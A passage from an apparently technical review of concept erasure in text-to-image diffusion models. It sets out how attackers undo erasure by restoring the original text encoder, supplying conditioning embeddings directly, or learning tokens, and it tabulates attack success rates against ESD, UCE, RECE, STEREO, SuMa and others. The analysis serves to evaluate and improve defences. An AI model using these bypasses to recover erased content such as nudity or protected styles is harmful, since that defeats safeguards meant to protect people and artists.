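| "a harbour painted by Van Gogh" | z₁ | 0.90 | z₂ | 0.02 |
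| "an oil painting of a harbour" | z₂ | 0.02 | z₂ | 0.02 |
| "a photo of a teapot" | z₃ | 0.01 | z₃ | 0.01 |

Before the edit, the prompt-level risk is 0.90. Afterwards the best any prompt can do is 0.02. The conditioning-level risk is max(0.90, 0.02, 0.01) = 0.90 both times, because z₁ is still a valid input to the denoiser. An attacker who can only type now needs 50 pictures on average to get one Van Gogh, while an attacker who supplies z₁ needs 1.1.

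The gap between the prompt-level risk and the conditioning-level risk has grown from zero to 0.88. In general, an encoder edit widens the gap by as much as it lowers the prompt-level risk. So we can't infer anything about the conditioning-level risk from a very low attack success rate against prompts.

### Putting the original encoder back

In the limiting case, the attacker replaces the edited encoder τ′ with the original encoder τ₀ and does not have to search for anything. This turns the edited model, G∘τ′, back into the original model, G∘τ₀, with identical weights. The same prompt and seed then give the same picture as before the erasure, apart from rounding.

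This attacker needs no gradients or example pictures. The erasure method and the choice of concepts don't matter either, since all the erased concepts come back together. The edited parts of a model are also easy to find. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) study a publisher who starts from public weights, erases some concepts without announcing which, and releases the result. Their attacker compares the two sets of weights matrix by matrix, including the text encoder's, and treats a matrix as edited if its relative change exceeds 10⁻⁸. The smallest edit in their experiments was about ten thousand times larger than that, so edits were unlikely to be confused with numerical noise. Deng and colleagues then infer the erased concepts from the changed weights, which takes seconds, but someone who only wants the old model back can skip that step.

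Restoring the original encoder also restores the quality of ordinary pictures, which the edit had reduced. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary pictures had worse FID and CLIP scores with the encoder trained with AdvUnlearn to erase nudity than with the original encoder. So even a user with no interest in the erased concept has a reason to swap the original back in.

The attacker can get the same pictures without changing any of the edited model's weights. They can run the original encoder separately, save its output for the prompt and give that output to the denoiser. The denoiser receives identical numbers either way.

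The bypass works but is unnecessary when the original model is public. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, has been freely available since 2022, so a person who wants it to generate images in Van Gogh's style can download it instead of restoring it from an edited version. The bypass matters more when a publisher trains a new denoiser on top of a public encoder and releases it only with an edited version of that encoder. Nobody outside the company has then ever had the complete unedited model, but anyone can assemble it from the released denoiser and the public encoder.

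### Which encoders current models use

Developers mostly use existing text encoders, so the original encoder is often available. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) examines CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. Farashah and colleagues list two CLIP encoders of different sizes and T5-XXL, a language model from Google, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FLUX.1-dev uses the smaller of those CLIP encoders and T5-XXL. All of these encoders are public.

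The conditioning embedding in FLUX.1-dev has two parts. CLIP produces a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 produces a vector for each token. An attacker who bypasses the encoders must supply both parts, but the argument is the same because z can stand for the pair.

More recent image generators tend to encode text with a general-purpose model that handles both text and images. Willison's *Qwen-Image* describes the first image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team, released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. It has a 20-billion-parameter transformer and builds on Qwen2.5-VL, which the team had already published. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Launch* (2026) reports that its successor from May 2026 uses Qwen3-VL as its encoder. The team has also published Qwen3-VL separately.

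The files are divided the same way. *Qwen-Image-fork*, a user's copy of the first model's repository on Hugging Face, has one folder for the text encoder and another for the transformer that generates the image. Companies also still release models that users are meant to modify. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), announced in October, has 5.6 billion parameters and open weights, and includes a base version for fine-tuning.

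The attacker does not need the option in Hugging Face's library to supply ready-made embeddings. Any program that runs the text encoder and the denoiser as separate networks has to pass the encoder's output to the denoiser, and a person who runs the program on their own computer can replace that output with other embeddings.

The strongest evidence that text encoders are interchangeable comes from the people who build robust ones. Zhang and colleagues present it as an advantage of AdvUnlearn that a developer can train the encoder once and load it into other models, and Lee and colleagues describe HiRM as a reusable safety patch. Anyone who can load a robust encoder can also put the original back. Restoring the original works better than installing the robust one, because the denoiser learned to follow the original, while a robust encoder loses some of its effect in a denoiser it was not trained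 for.

*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) tests DreamShaper, a community model, with an encoder edited to erase the Eiffel Tower and with an unedited one. The tower disappears only with the edited encoder. The paper concludes that erasing a concept from an encoder also removes it from any model that uses that encoder, which is roughly right as long as the model keeps using the edited encoder.

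### Does the edit really leave the denoiser's behaviour alone?

These methods are designed to edit the encoder while leaving G unchanged. Farashah and colleagues state that h is a fixed function throughout training, and their proof depends on it. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) goes further and trains the encoder without using the denoiser at all. Its loss pushes the embeddings of 30,000 unwanted prompts far from where the original encoder put them, and keeps the embeddings of 30,000 harmless prompts close to their old positions. On four collections of hand-written prompts for nudity, this removed about 99% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in the original model's pictures. The unwanted prompts now produce different embeddings, but the denoiser still accepts the old ones and responds to them exactly as it did before.

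Training the encoder better would not help. Farashah and colleagues prove that, if the encoder and discriminator have unlimited capacity, TEA's training has an equilibrium at which concept prompts and harmless prompts produce identical distributions of embeddings. Even at that equilibrium, the best result the method could achieve, h is the same function as before training.

There is one way in which an encoder edit can affect what the denoiser does with an untouched embedding, and that is through the null prompt. The guidance formula combines two predictions, and rearranging it gives

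α·D(xₜ, t, z) − (α − 1)·D(xₜ, t, ∅)

With α = 7.5, a common choice, the prediction for the null prompt has a weight of −6.5. If the edited encoder maps the empty prompt to a different embedding, it changes every picture, including those made from an embedding the attacker supplied. G therefore stays the same only if the null condition does. However, the null condition is also a conditioning embedding, so the attacker can supply the original version of it too. Restoring the original encoder automatically restores both the prompt embedding and the null embedding.

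Premise 1 would still hold if the developers had trained the encoder and the denoiser together, as Rombach and colleagues did in their first text-to-image model. Joint training shapes the weights of both networks, but editing one network afterward doesn't change the other's weights. Joint training can, however, make the original encoder hard to obtain, because no other project will have published it.

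Joint training also seems to be less common for large models. *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (2024) covers erasure only in the image-generating network, partly because the text encoder may be a large language model that stays frozen, with the embeddings of all training captions computed in advance. A denoiser trained this way has learned from stored embeddings, the same kind of input an attacker would give it.

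Some developers of community models adjust the text encoder, so the one they end up with is very similar to the public CLIP but not identical. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very similar encoder is good enough. Their encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the CLIP score by 0.017 in DreamShaper, compared with 0.021 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. The FID rose somewhat more in DreamShaper (by 4.4, against 2.6), so the mismatch reduced image quality, but DreamShaper still followed ordinary prompts.

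A publisher could try to make the original public encoder useless, for example by multiplying every embedding by a secret invertible matrix R and building R⁻¹ into the denoiser's key and value matrices. Ordinary prompts would still give the same pictures, but the public encoder's output would no longer work with the denoiser. This takes away the attacker's easiest route, but it does not reduce the conditioning-level risk, because the new function h(R⁻¹z) has the same maximum as h, at a different embedding. To lower the maximum, the publisher has to change what the denoiser can draw, and then the method is no longer encoder-side erasure.

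### Can the attacker reach the denoiser?

Premise 2 is false for a hosted service that offers only a text box. The company runs both the text encoder and the denoiser, so users cannot give the denoiser their own embeddings, and the relevant risk is attacks through the prompt.

*SafeGuider* (2025) describes a filter that inspects one row of the conditioning embedding, the row for the end-of-text token, where CLIP gathers the meaning of the whole prompt. In one test of the filter, its developers took the embedding of a forbidden prompt and replaced that row with the corresponding row from a harmless prompt. The altered embedding passed. They did not consider this a practical attack, because no prompt produces the altered embedding, and the highest success rate they report for any adaptive attack is 1.84%. That reasoning is sound for a hosted service but not for a model the user runs at home,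 because that user doesn't need a prompt that produces the embedding and could switch the filter off anyway.

A publisher could compromise by releasing the denoiser and keeping the encoder private, but users would still need embeddings to run the denoiser. They would either get embeddings from the publisher's server and feed them in themselves, or supply their own. In both cases the publisher is inviting people to do what premise 2 describes. Keeping the encoder private does make a suitable embedding harder to find, which is relevant to premise 3.

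The most serious objection to premise 2 is that some models may have no encoder to skip. The notation M = G∘τ applies only if text processing ends before image generation begins, which is not true of every current architecture.

The argument also applies to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, even though text and image positions attend to each other inside their transformers. The transformers process the text further, but their initial text input is still the output of separate encoders, which an attacker can replace in the usual way.

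GLM-Image, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an intermediate case. *Refining Words in Pictures* explains that a language model with 9 billion parameters first generates the layout of the image, and a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters then fills in the details, helped by a small additional text encoder. An attacker could still supply data at the boundary between the two networks, but the language model does much more than encode text. If a developer erased a concept from the language model alone, the attacker would have to supply a suitable layout as well as a description. Restoring the original language model would still undo the erasure.

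HiDream-O1-Image is an exception. *CollageAttack* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, built on what its developers call a pixel-level unified transformer. If one network handles both text and pixels, an attacker has no separate encoder output to replace, so the argument doesn't apply. Encoder-side erasure doesn't apply either, because any edit changes weights that also help to generate the image. If more developers adopt this design, both the defence and this objection to it will become less relevant.

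### How hard is it to find an embedding?

An embedding with a high h exists, because the original encoder produced one whenever somebody typed "Van Gogh" and the edit did not change what the denoiser does with it. We don't yet know how hard it is for an attacker to obtain that embedding or a similar one.

An attacker who has the original encoder can compute an embedding by running the encoder once. The embedding is also small, about 118 kilobytes in the first Stable Diffusion at two bytes per number. One person could compute it and share it, and it would work in every copy of the same denoiser.

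Without the original encoder, the attacker has to search for an embedding that works. Attackers have often done something similar with token embeddings, under harder conditions. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* assumes an attacker with some example pictures and a moderately large amount of computing power. In its tests on ten kinds of object, ESD had cut the share of recognisable pictures to 0.2% on average when the prompt named the object. A learned token raised it to 60.1%, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. Results with the learned token ranged from 6.2% for cassette players, which even the unedited model seldom drew recognisably (6.4%), to 94.2% for parachutes. Each search could adjust only one token's vector and had to use a denoiser trained not to draw the object, whereas encoder-side erasure leaves the denoiser without such training.

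In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 optimisation steps to learn a token embedding for each reference picture. They also tested an attacker who has no access to the erased model and instead learns the embedding on the unedited model, then transfers it. The three erasure methods they examined all change the denoiser, so this transfer can work only to the extent that the original and edited denoisers still respond alike. If the defender changes only the encoder, both models have the same denoiser, and a conditioning embedding learned on one has exactly the same effect in the other.

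An attacker who searches for a whole conditioning embedding has 77 times as many numbers to adjust as one who searches for a token. The best available solution is at least as good, because the candidates include everything the original encoder could produce, but a good solution can be harder to find. Deckers and colleagues found that vectors of unusual length give corrupted pictures, so much of the space is useless. A search with so many free numbers may also reproduce the example pictures instead of learning the object or style they have in common. Deckers and colleagues did optimise whole conditioning embeddings successfully, so the procedure works, but they were improving pictures that the model could already make from the prompt, which is probably easier than recovering a missing concept.

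Premise 3 holds wherever the original encoder is public, as it is for Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and the Qwen image models. It probably also holds for a model whose encoder has always been private, but that is untested.

### Why learned tokens do not measure the bypass

It would be natural to take the results of CCE, the textual-inversion attack, as a measure of how well encoder-side erasure resists attacks on embeddings. But a learned token still has to pass through the edited encoder. Let u stand for any sequence of token embeddings, including ones that correspond to no real word. Then

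max over p of h(τ′(p)) ≤ max over u of h(τ′(u)) ≤ max over z of h(z)

The left side is the prompt-level risk, and the right side is the conditioning-level risk. CCE gives a lower bound on the middle quantity, and only for sequences with a single free vector.

Using CCE against AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues got a church in 36% of attempts. With the original encoder in place, the same prompts produced a church every time, partly because they had checked in advance that the unedited model could draw the objects in their test prompts. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 28% and 100%. Treating the 36% as the risk from an attacker with full access would understate that risk by a factor of almost three.

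If an encoder ignored its input and always returned the embedding for "a photo of a teapot", no prompt or learned token could produce an image in Van Gogh's style, so CCE would score zero. But the denoiser could still generate that style as well as before, and putting the original encoder back would restore access to it. A low score for CCE may therefore mean only that the encoder blocks learned tokens well.

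Published tests have mostly covered the left and middle terms of that inequality. In the extended version of their paper, from August 2026, Xiang and colleagues sort existing attacks on erased models into prompt searches and token-embedding searches, and criticise both for relying on the text pathway. Their own attack avoids this by leaving the prompt empty and searching for an initial latent, so it does not show what a chosen conditioning embedding would do. M-ErasureBench covers prompts, learned tokens and initial latents, but no encoder-side method.

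There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker restores the original encoder of a model protected this way, or optimises the conditioning embedding against such a model. The conclusion rests on the fact that the model applies a text encoder and then a denoiser, and that the edit changes only the encoder.

The lack of a separate experiment hardly weakens the argument about restoring the original encoder. Zhang and colleagues ran four denoisers with both the original encoder and AdvUnlearn's. With the original encoders, attack success rates were between 83.10% and 100%. An attacker who put those encoders back would get the same rates, because the order in which someone swaps files doesn't change the weights. A separate experiment could reveal only a mistake in the software. An experiment on direct optimisation would be useful, however. Composition guarantees that a suitable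 embedding exists, but we can't infer from it how many steps a search takes, how often it fails, or whether the result works as well for new scenes as for the example pictures.

### The attacker the defence is meant to stop

Developers of encoder-side methods do not claim to stop every attacker. Farashah and colleagues assume that attackers can use the model's inputs but cannot change its weights, and they name retraining on a small set of pictures as a problem for future work. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies the same limit to its own attacks because anyone who can retrain the model can trivially bring a concept back.

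A rule against changing weights does not clearly exclude the bypass. An attacker who puts the original encoder back into the model breaks the rule, but one who runs that encoder separately and passes its output to the denoiser gets identical images without breaking it. Whether the second procedure counts as acting "through the inputs" depends on whether that phrase means the prompt alone or anything the denoiser accepts. Farashah and colleagues tested only attacks that end in a prompt, which suggests they meant the prompt alone. On that reading, premise 4 is false for TEA, and the argument shows a limit of the method that its developers had more or less stated.

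Hu and colleagues mention malicious users, who produce harmful pictures intentionally, and regular users, who do so by accident. Regular users have no reason to bypass the encoder to get a picture they never wanted, so premise 4 is false of them too. Among malicious users, premises 1 to 3 apply only to those who have downloaded the weights, not to those who can only type into a website. The first three premises don't settle whether a defence for open-weight models has to stop the people with the weights, or whether any defence could.

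## Whether erasure inside the denoiser withstands arbitrary embeddings

An attacker who supplies embeddings can get whatever h allows, and h depends only on G, so a developer has to change G to stop this attacker. In practice that means changing the denoiser, since the decoder only turns finished latents into pixels. Erasure inside the denoiser is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because a developer who lowers h at some embeddings can leave it high at others, and the attacker needs only one of those.

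Changing the denoiser does at least block the simplest attack, which is to supply the original encoder's embedding for "Van Gogh". Most denoiser-side methods keep the original encoder, so the usual test of prompting with the concept's name already covers that embedding, and ESD does well on it. In the earlier example with three embeddings, an edit of this kind would lower the 0.90 itself. The attacker then has to search for a different embedding, so the protection depends on how often that search succeeds.

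### Why a list of embeddings leaves others open

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a denoiser-side method from 2023, makes the problem easy to see because its edit has an exact formula. It replaces the key and value matrices of cross-attention in one computation, without training. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* describes UCE as changing the keys and values for a list of text embeddings while changing those of other listed concepts as little as possible.

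Write W₀ for one of the original matrices, cᵢ for the vectors to edit, vᵢ for the outputs they should now give, and pⱼ for the vectors to preserve. For Van Gogh, vᵢ might be the output that "art" used to give. The new matrix W minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W − W₀ = Σᵢ (vᵢ − W₀cᵢ) cᵢᵀ M⁻¹, where M = Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ

(If M has no inverse, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix gives it one.) Let r be any row of an embedding that an attacker supplies. With a single edited vector c, the output for r changes by (v − W₀c) times the number cᵀM⁻¹r. When that number is zero, the edited matrix produces the same output for r as the old one.

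Suppose rows had only three numbers, the edited vector was (1, 0, 0), and the preserved vector was (0, 1, 0). The edit's effect on a row would then depend only on the row's first number. The row (0, 0, 1), which is on neither list, would produce the same keys and values as before the edit.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a row has 768 numbers, and the condition cᵀM⁻¹r = 0 is one equation, so the rows unaffected by the edit form a 767-dimensional space. With k edited vectors, the space has at least 768 − k dimensions. M does not depend on W₀, so the same rows are unaffected in every cross-attention layer. If the edit affects no row of an embedding or of the null condition, the edited denoiser produces exactly the same picture as the original.

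The algebra doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, because every embedding that evokes Van Gogh might have a large component in the edited direction. But the edit gives no reason to expect this, and a developer who wants to preserve other painters' styles has a reason to make the edit narrow.

RECE, a successor to UCE, lengthens the list of edited embeddings by repeatedly finding new ones that bring the concept back and editing those too. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested both methods on the same concepts. RECE's extra edits helped much more against prompts than against learned token embeddings. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt attack, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 26.8% of UCE's pictures and 7.2% of RECE's. With a learned token embedding, the figures were 71.2% and 58.2%.

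### Concept inversion on seven erased models

Minh Pham and four colleagues published the attack with learned tokens in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* in 2023. They called it concept inversion, and the earlier tables list it as CCE. They suspected that erased models behave much like input filters. Developers had tested these models mainly on the concept's name and related prompts, so a model could pass by blocking only those.

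The attacker has the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, and runs textual inversion on a few pictures of the concept from an image search. When the developer has edited the denoiser, the learned token passes through the original encoder, so a successful attack proves that the edited denoiser has a high h at some embedding, which refutes the claim that the edit is sufficient.

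The table gives the average share of recognisable pictures for ten kinds of object on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model scores 77.9%.

| Method | What it changes | Object's name in the prompt | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Concept Ablation (CA) | Denoiser | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Denoiser | 3.9% | 44.6% |
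| Selective Amnesia | Denoiser | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | Guidance at run time | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Guidance at run time | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The average across all seven methods rises from 9.89% to 57.94%. The average for the five that change the denoiser's weights rises from 3.5% to 50.0%. Ordinary textual inversion failed against the two run-time methods, so Pham and colleagues adapted the objective to each, which is why they assume the attacker knows the method. Someone running the model at home could also just switch those two methods off.

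Pham and colleagues' attack recovered some erased objects far more often than others, so their claim that it "fully" circumvents all seven methods is too strong. Against Forget-Me-Not, the learned token recovered parachutes in 93.4% of pictures, but churches and English springer spaniels in none. Against Selective Amnesia, it recovered French horns in 87.0% and chain saws in only 2.0%. Another search might still recover the objects that this one rarely or never did.

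For art styles, 50 people compared generated pictures with real works by the imitated artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style matched. The erased models averaged 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 when it used the learned token. Pictures made with the learned tokens even scored higher than the unedited model's, perhaps because the attacker learned the tokens from the artist's real works, while the unedited model had only the name. With the tokens, the erased models could also place the recovered concepts in new scenes about as well as the unedited model did, as measured by CLIP score.

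### Tokens learned on the edited and on the original model

Pham and colleagues found a learned token for Van Gogh's style on an erased model, and it also worked in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. In M-ErasureBench, published in December 2025, Weng and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the original model to erased ones. They tested ten everyday categories, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used a general object detector to count the pictures in which the erased category reappeared. Receler, one of the three methods they tested, trains the denoiser against adversarial prompts.

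| What the attacker supplies | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The category's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| A token learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | Slightly above 12.4% |
| A token learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

The unedited model draws the named category in 96.1% of pictures, and an attacker with the weights of an ESD or UCE model can restore nearly that rate. Adversarial training makes Receler as robust to Ring-A-Bell's prompts as to plain ones, but Receler still fails more than half the time against tokens learned on the model itself.

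Both directions of transfer would be explained if the edit lowers h in one region of embeddings and leaves it roughly unchanged elsewhere. A token that works on the erased model must lie outside that region, where the two denoisers behave alike, so it also works on the original. A token learned on the original model can lie anywhere that evokes the concept, and often lies inside the region where the edit lowered h. The fourth row of the table supports this explanation. Weng and colleagues added a little random noise to each reference picture before learning the token, to shift the token's meaning. The success rate against ESD rose from 41.2% to 74.0%, although the attacker still knew nothing about the edited weights.

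Weng and colleagues think white-box access is rarely realistic, but the last row of the table applies to any model with open weights. The set-up favours the attacker, though. Each token came from a single picture made by the unedited model, and Weng and colleagues tested it in the same prompt templates that had produced those pictures. This is easier than learning a category from unrelated photographs. Their detector also finds the named category far more often in ESD's pictures than Pham and colleagues' classifier did, so the table's figures can be safely compared only with each other.

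### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly disturb the link between text and image. Lu and colleagues make this idea more precise by distinguishing two ways an edit can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when prompted for it, but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the concept becomes unlikely however the model is steered. The steering stays intact, so prompting for the concept produces something similar that the model can still generate.

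Bayes' rule shows why the distinction matters for arbitrary embeddings:

P(x|z) ∝ P(x) · P(z|x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to draw picture x without text, and P(z|x) is how strongly it associates x with embedding z. Avoidance changes P(z|x) for embeddings near the concept's name. Destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of the concept, and P(x) appears in the formula for every z.

However, P(x) has to become very small. Suppose a model draws a church in one of 1,000 pictures without text and in 80% of pictures when the prompt asks for one. The prompt multiplies the odds of a church by about 4,000. If a developer makes churches ten times rarer without text but leaves the prompt's association with churches unchanged, the prompt still produces a church in about 29% of pictures, and an attacker may find an embedding with a stronger association. To get below 1%, the developer has to make churches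 several hundred times rarer without text. These figures are only illustrative, because a real denoiser learns its predictions with and without text side by side and so follows Bayes' rule only loosely.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Two of them, gradient ascent and task vectors, aim to destroy the model's knowledge of the concept. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the denoiser gets worse at the concept, and task vectors subtract a learned change from the weights. Another method, STEREO, collects learned tokens and erases them together. The table gives the classification accuracies from the study's preprint.

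| Method | Name in the prompt | Learned token | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

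None of the seven exceeds 4.4% in the column for the concept's name. But the learned token recovers the concept most of the time from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, in about a third of cases from ESD-u, and seldom from the last three.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on concepts the models were not meant to forget, which the last column reports (higher is better). The unedited model scores 78.0% on the concepts in the study. UCE stays close to that at 75.0%, while STEREO (52.8%) and gradient ascent (52.2%) each lose roughly a third of the original accuracy. Task vectors resist learned tokens as well as STEREO does and keep more accuracy (60.4%), but they are less robust against prompts.

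In the gradient ascent row, the token learned by textual inversion succeeds in 0.6% of cases and the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk in 6.5%. The risk from arbitrary embeddings is at least as high as the prompt attack shows, so testing only textual inversion would have underestimated it by a factor of ten.

### Probes that do not search for an embedding

Lu and colleagues also tested the edited models without changing the prompt. These tests change the denoiser's non-text inputs, so they don't measure h directly, but they help distinguish avoidance from destruction.

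In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. When the original model ran 10 steps, UCE restored the concept in 62.1% of pictures, ESD-x in 54.8%, RECE in 45.4%, ESD-u in 36.9%, task vectors in 6.1% and gradient ascent in 3.2%. STEREO stops nearly all learned tokens, but it still restored the concept in 21.2% of pictures after 10 steps, up from 3.2% after 5.

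Another probe uses the ordinary prompt and no optimisation, but adds extra random noise after every denoising step so that the image can deviate further from the edited model's normal path. Lu and colleagues tried several noise strengths and kept the image closest to the concept by CLIP score. This recovered the concept in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, compared with 11.0% for task vectors, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. The probe sometimes recovered a church where both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

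In the inpainting probe, the edited model fills in a hidden part of a picture of the concept. The CLIP score inside the hidden part is more informative here than the classifier, which sees the whole picture, most of which is the original. The score was 29.5 for the unedited model, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. With task vectors, the model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues count as avoidance, did better here than gradient ascent, their clearest case of destruction, though they say the division is not absolute.

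As the edit grew stronger under gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept and tended to settle on one replacement. Under ESD, they moved towards what the model draws without a prompt, and varied much more.

The NeurIPS version of Lu and colleagues' paper adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained on latents, steers each denoising step towards the concept. With it, they found traces of concepts even in models that had withstood the other probes. They conclude that most existing methods make a model avoid a concept without destroying it.

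### Training the denoiser on embeddings

A developer who knows about these attacks can train against them. The most direct attempt is RACE, by Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*. Like AdvUnlearn, it alternates between an attack and a repair, but it changes the denoiser, and its attack adjusts the conditioning embedding itself. Starting from z_c, the embedding of the concept's name, it searches for a small change δ that helps the edited denoiser D′ to reconstruct a picture of the concept:

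minimise ‖ε − D′(xₜ, t, z_c + δ)‖², with no number in δ larger than r

The repair then applies ESD's loss at z_c + δ instead of z_c, so the denoiser learns to steer away from the concept throughout a small neighbourhood. The attack uses a single noise level to limit the compute needed for training. Kim and colleagues also tried the attack alone on an ESD model from which nudity had been erased, and it brought the content back. This is direct evidence that ESD leaves h high at conditioning embeddings very close to the one it was trained on.

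RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style, from 68% to 38% for churches and from 60% to 38% for parachutes. Accuracy on other classes was 53% with churches erased and 41% with parachutes erased, compared with 57% for ESD in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that clearing the neighbourhood of one concept also affects nearby concepts.

Extending the erasure to synonyms hardly helped. When Kim and colleagues erased nudity along with the three terms closest to it by CLIP similarity, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 47% to 46%. The FID rose from 25.16 to 30.97.

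The RACE paper tested its method against prompts, which it regarded as the realistic threat for online services. *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) later attacked RACE with learned tokens. It averaged the results over three objects (English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls) and over three characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2), and tested Van Gogh's style separately. Each table cell gives the success rate of CCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, followed by the FID.

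| Method | Objects | Van Gogh's style | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 84%, FID 17.0 | 86%, FID 17.0 | 97%, FID 17.0 |
| CA | 78%, FID 19.3 | 79%, FID 18.0 | 97%, FID 18.4 |
| RACE | 74%, FID 26.3 | 82%, FID 21.3 | 95%, FID 24.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76%, FID 18.5 | 83%, FID 17.7 | 95%, FID 18.4 |
| STEREO | 5%, FID 27.3 | 0%, FID 28.0 | 3%, FID 27.0 |
| SuMa | 12%, FID 18.3 | 5%, FID 17.2 | 17%, FID 22.3 |

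RACE offers almost no protection against this attack because it trains only on embeddings near the concept's name, and a learned token can lead to embeddings far from it. The AdvUnlearn row is relevant to the disagreement described earlier about how well CCE works against that encoder. For Van Gogh's style, other researchers had measured 28% and 44%, and Nguyen and colleagues measured 83%, so the strength of the attack evidently depends a great deal on who carries it out.

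### How many embeddings a developer has to cover

STEREO and SuMa do much better because they search for tokens repeatedly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a developer using STEREO learns a token that evokes the concept, erases it, and repeats both steps on each newly erased model. The developer then returns to the original model and erases all the collected tokens at once.

Nguyen and colleagues investigated why this works. They first learned a token on the unedited model and collected the intermediate versions from the later part of the search, all of which evoked the concept. Erasing one of them with CA also erased the others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1. They then ran the search again on the erased model and found a new working token, whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. So an edit generalises to similar tokens, and the next attack succeeds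 by finding a dissimilar one.

Next they collected several tokens in this way and measured how well the first few predict the rest. For each new token, they computed the cosine of the angle between the token and its projection onto the span of those already collected. With three tokens collected, this cosine exceeded 0.6. Erasing three tokens with STEREO's final stage reduced the success rate of CCE to 3.21%, while erasing only two left it at 85.32%.

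Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a concept occupies a subspace and that three tokens are enough to cover it. Despite the striking jump between two tokens and three, the measurements don't show that the subspace contains everything that evokes the concept. A cosine of 0.6 means that the projection accounts for 36% of the new token's squared length, so 64% lies outside the subspace. The edit must generalise well beyond the directions in the collection, and only further attacks can show how far.

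SuMa is their attempt to keep STEREO's robustness without its damage to ordinary pictures. ESD and the final stage of STEREO push the concept away from its old position without specifying where it should go. SuMa gives it a destination. From each search it keeps both the final token, which might evoke Grumpy Cat, and an early one, which evokes something more general such as a cat. It passes both kinds through the text encoder and through each key or value matrix W, and trains W to minimise

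Σ ‖W τ(u) − P W τ(u)‖²

Here u runs over the final tokens, placed in a short phrase, and P projects onto the space of the early tokens' outputs. After training, the denoiser receives keys and values for Grumpy Cat that lie among those for more general concepts. A similar term preserves the early tokens' outputs, and CA's loss also redirects the noise prediction.

CA's loss is essential. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only the matrices, CCE found new tokens that evoked the concept in the edited model but not in the original. The edit had blocked old embeddings for the concept but made new ones evoke it. By contrast, the tokens that Pham and colleagues found worked in both models.

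SuMa worsens FID far less than STEREO does, except for characters, where it needed longer training. But FID could easily miss damage to other dog breeds or other trucks. The low attack success rates also call for caution, because Nguyen and colleagues used new example pictures for the final attack but searched with textual inversion, the same method that had supplied the tokens to erase. Both STEREO and SuMa thus perform best against the kind of search their developers anticipated.

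### Erasure that does not start from an input

Each of these methods begins with some embedding of the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) sets a different goal, which is that the edited model should be safe regardless of the input. The edit reflects this. The developer first trains the denoiser to draw the concept more readily, and then moves the weights the same way in reverse. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ_c for the weights after that training,

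θ′ = θ₀ − α(θ_c − θ₀)

No prompt appears in the formula, and a larger α gives a stronger edit.

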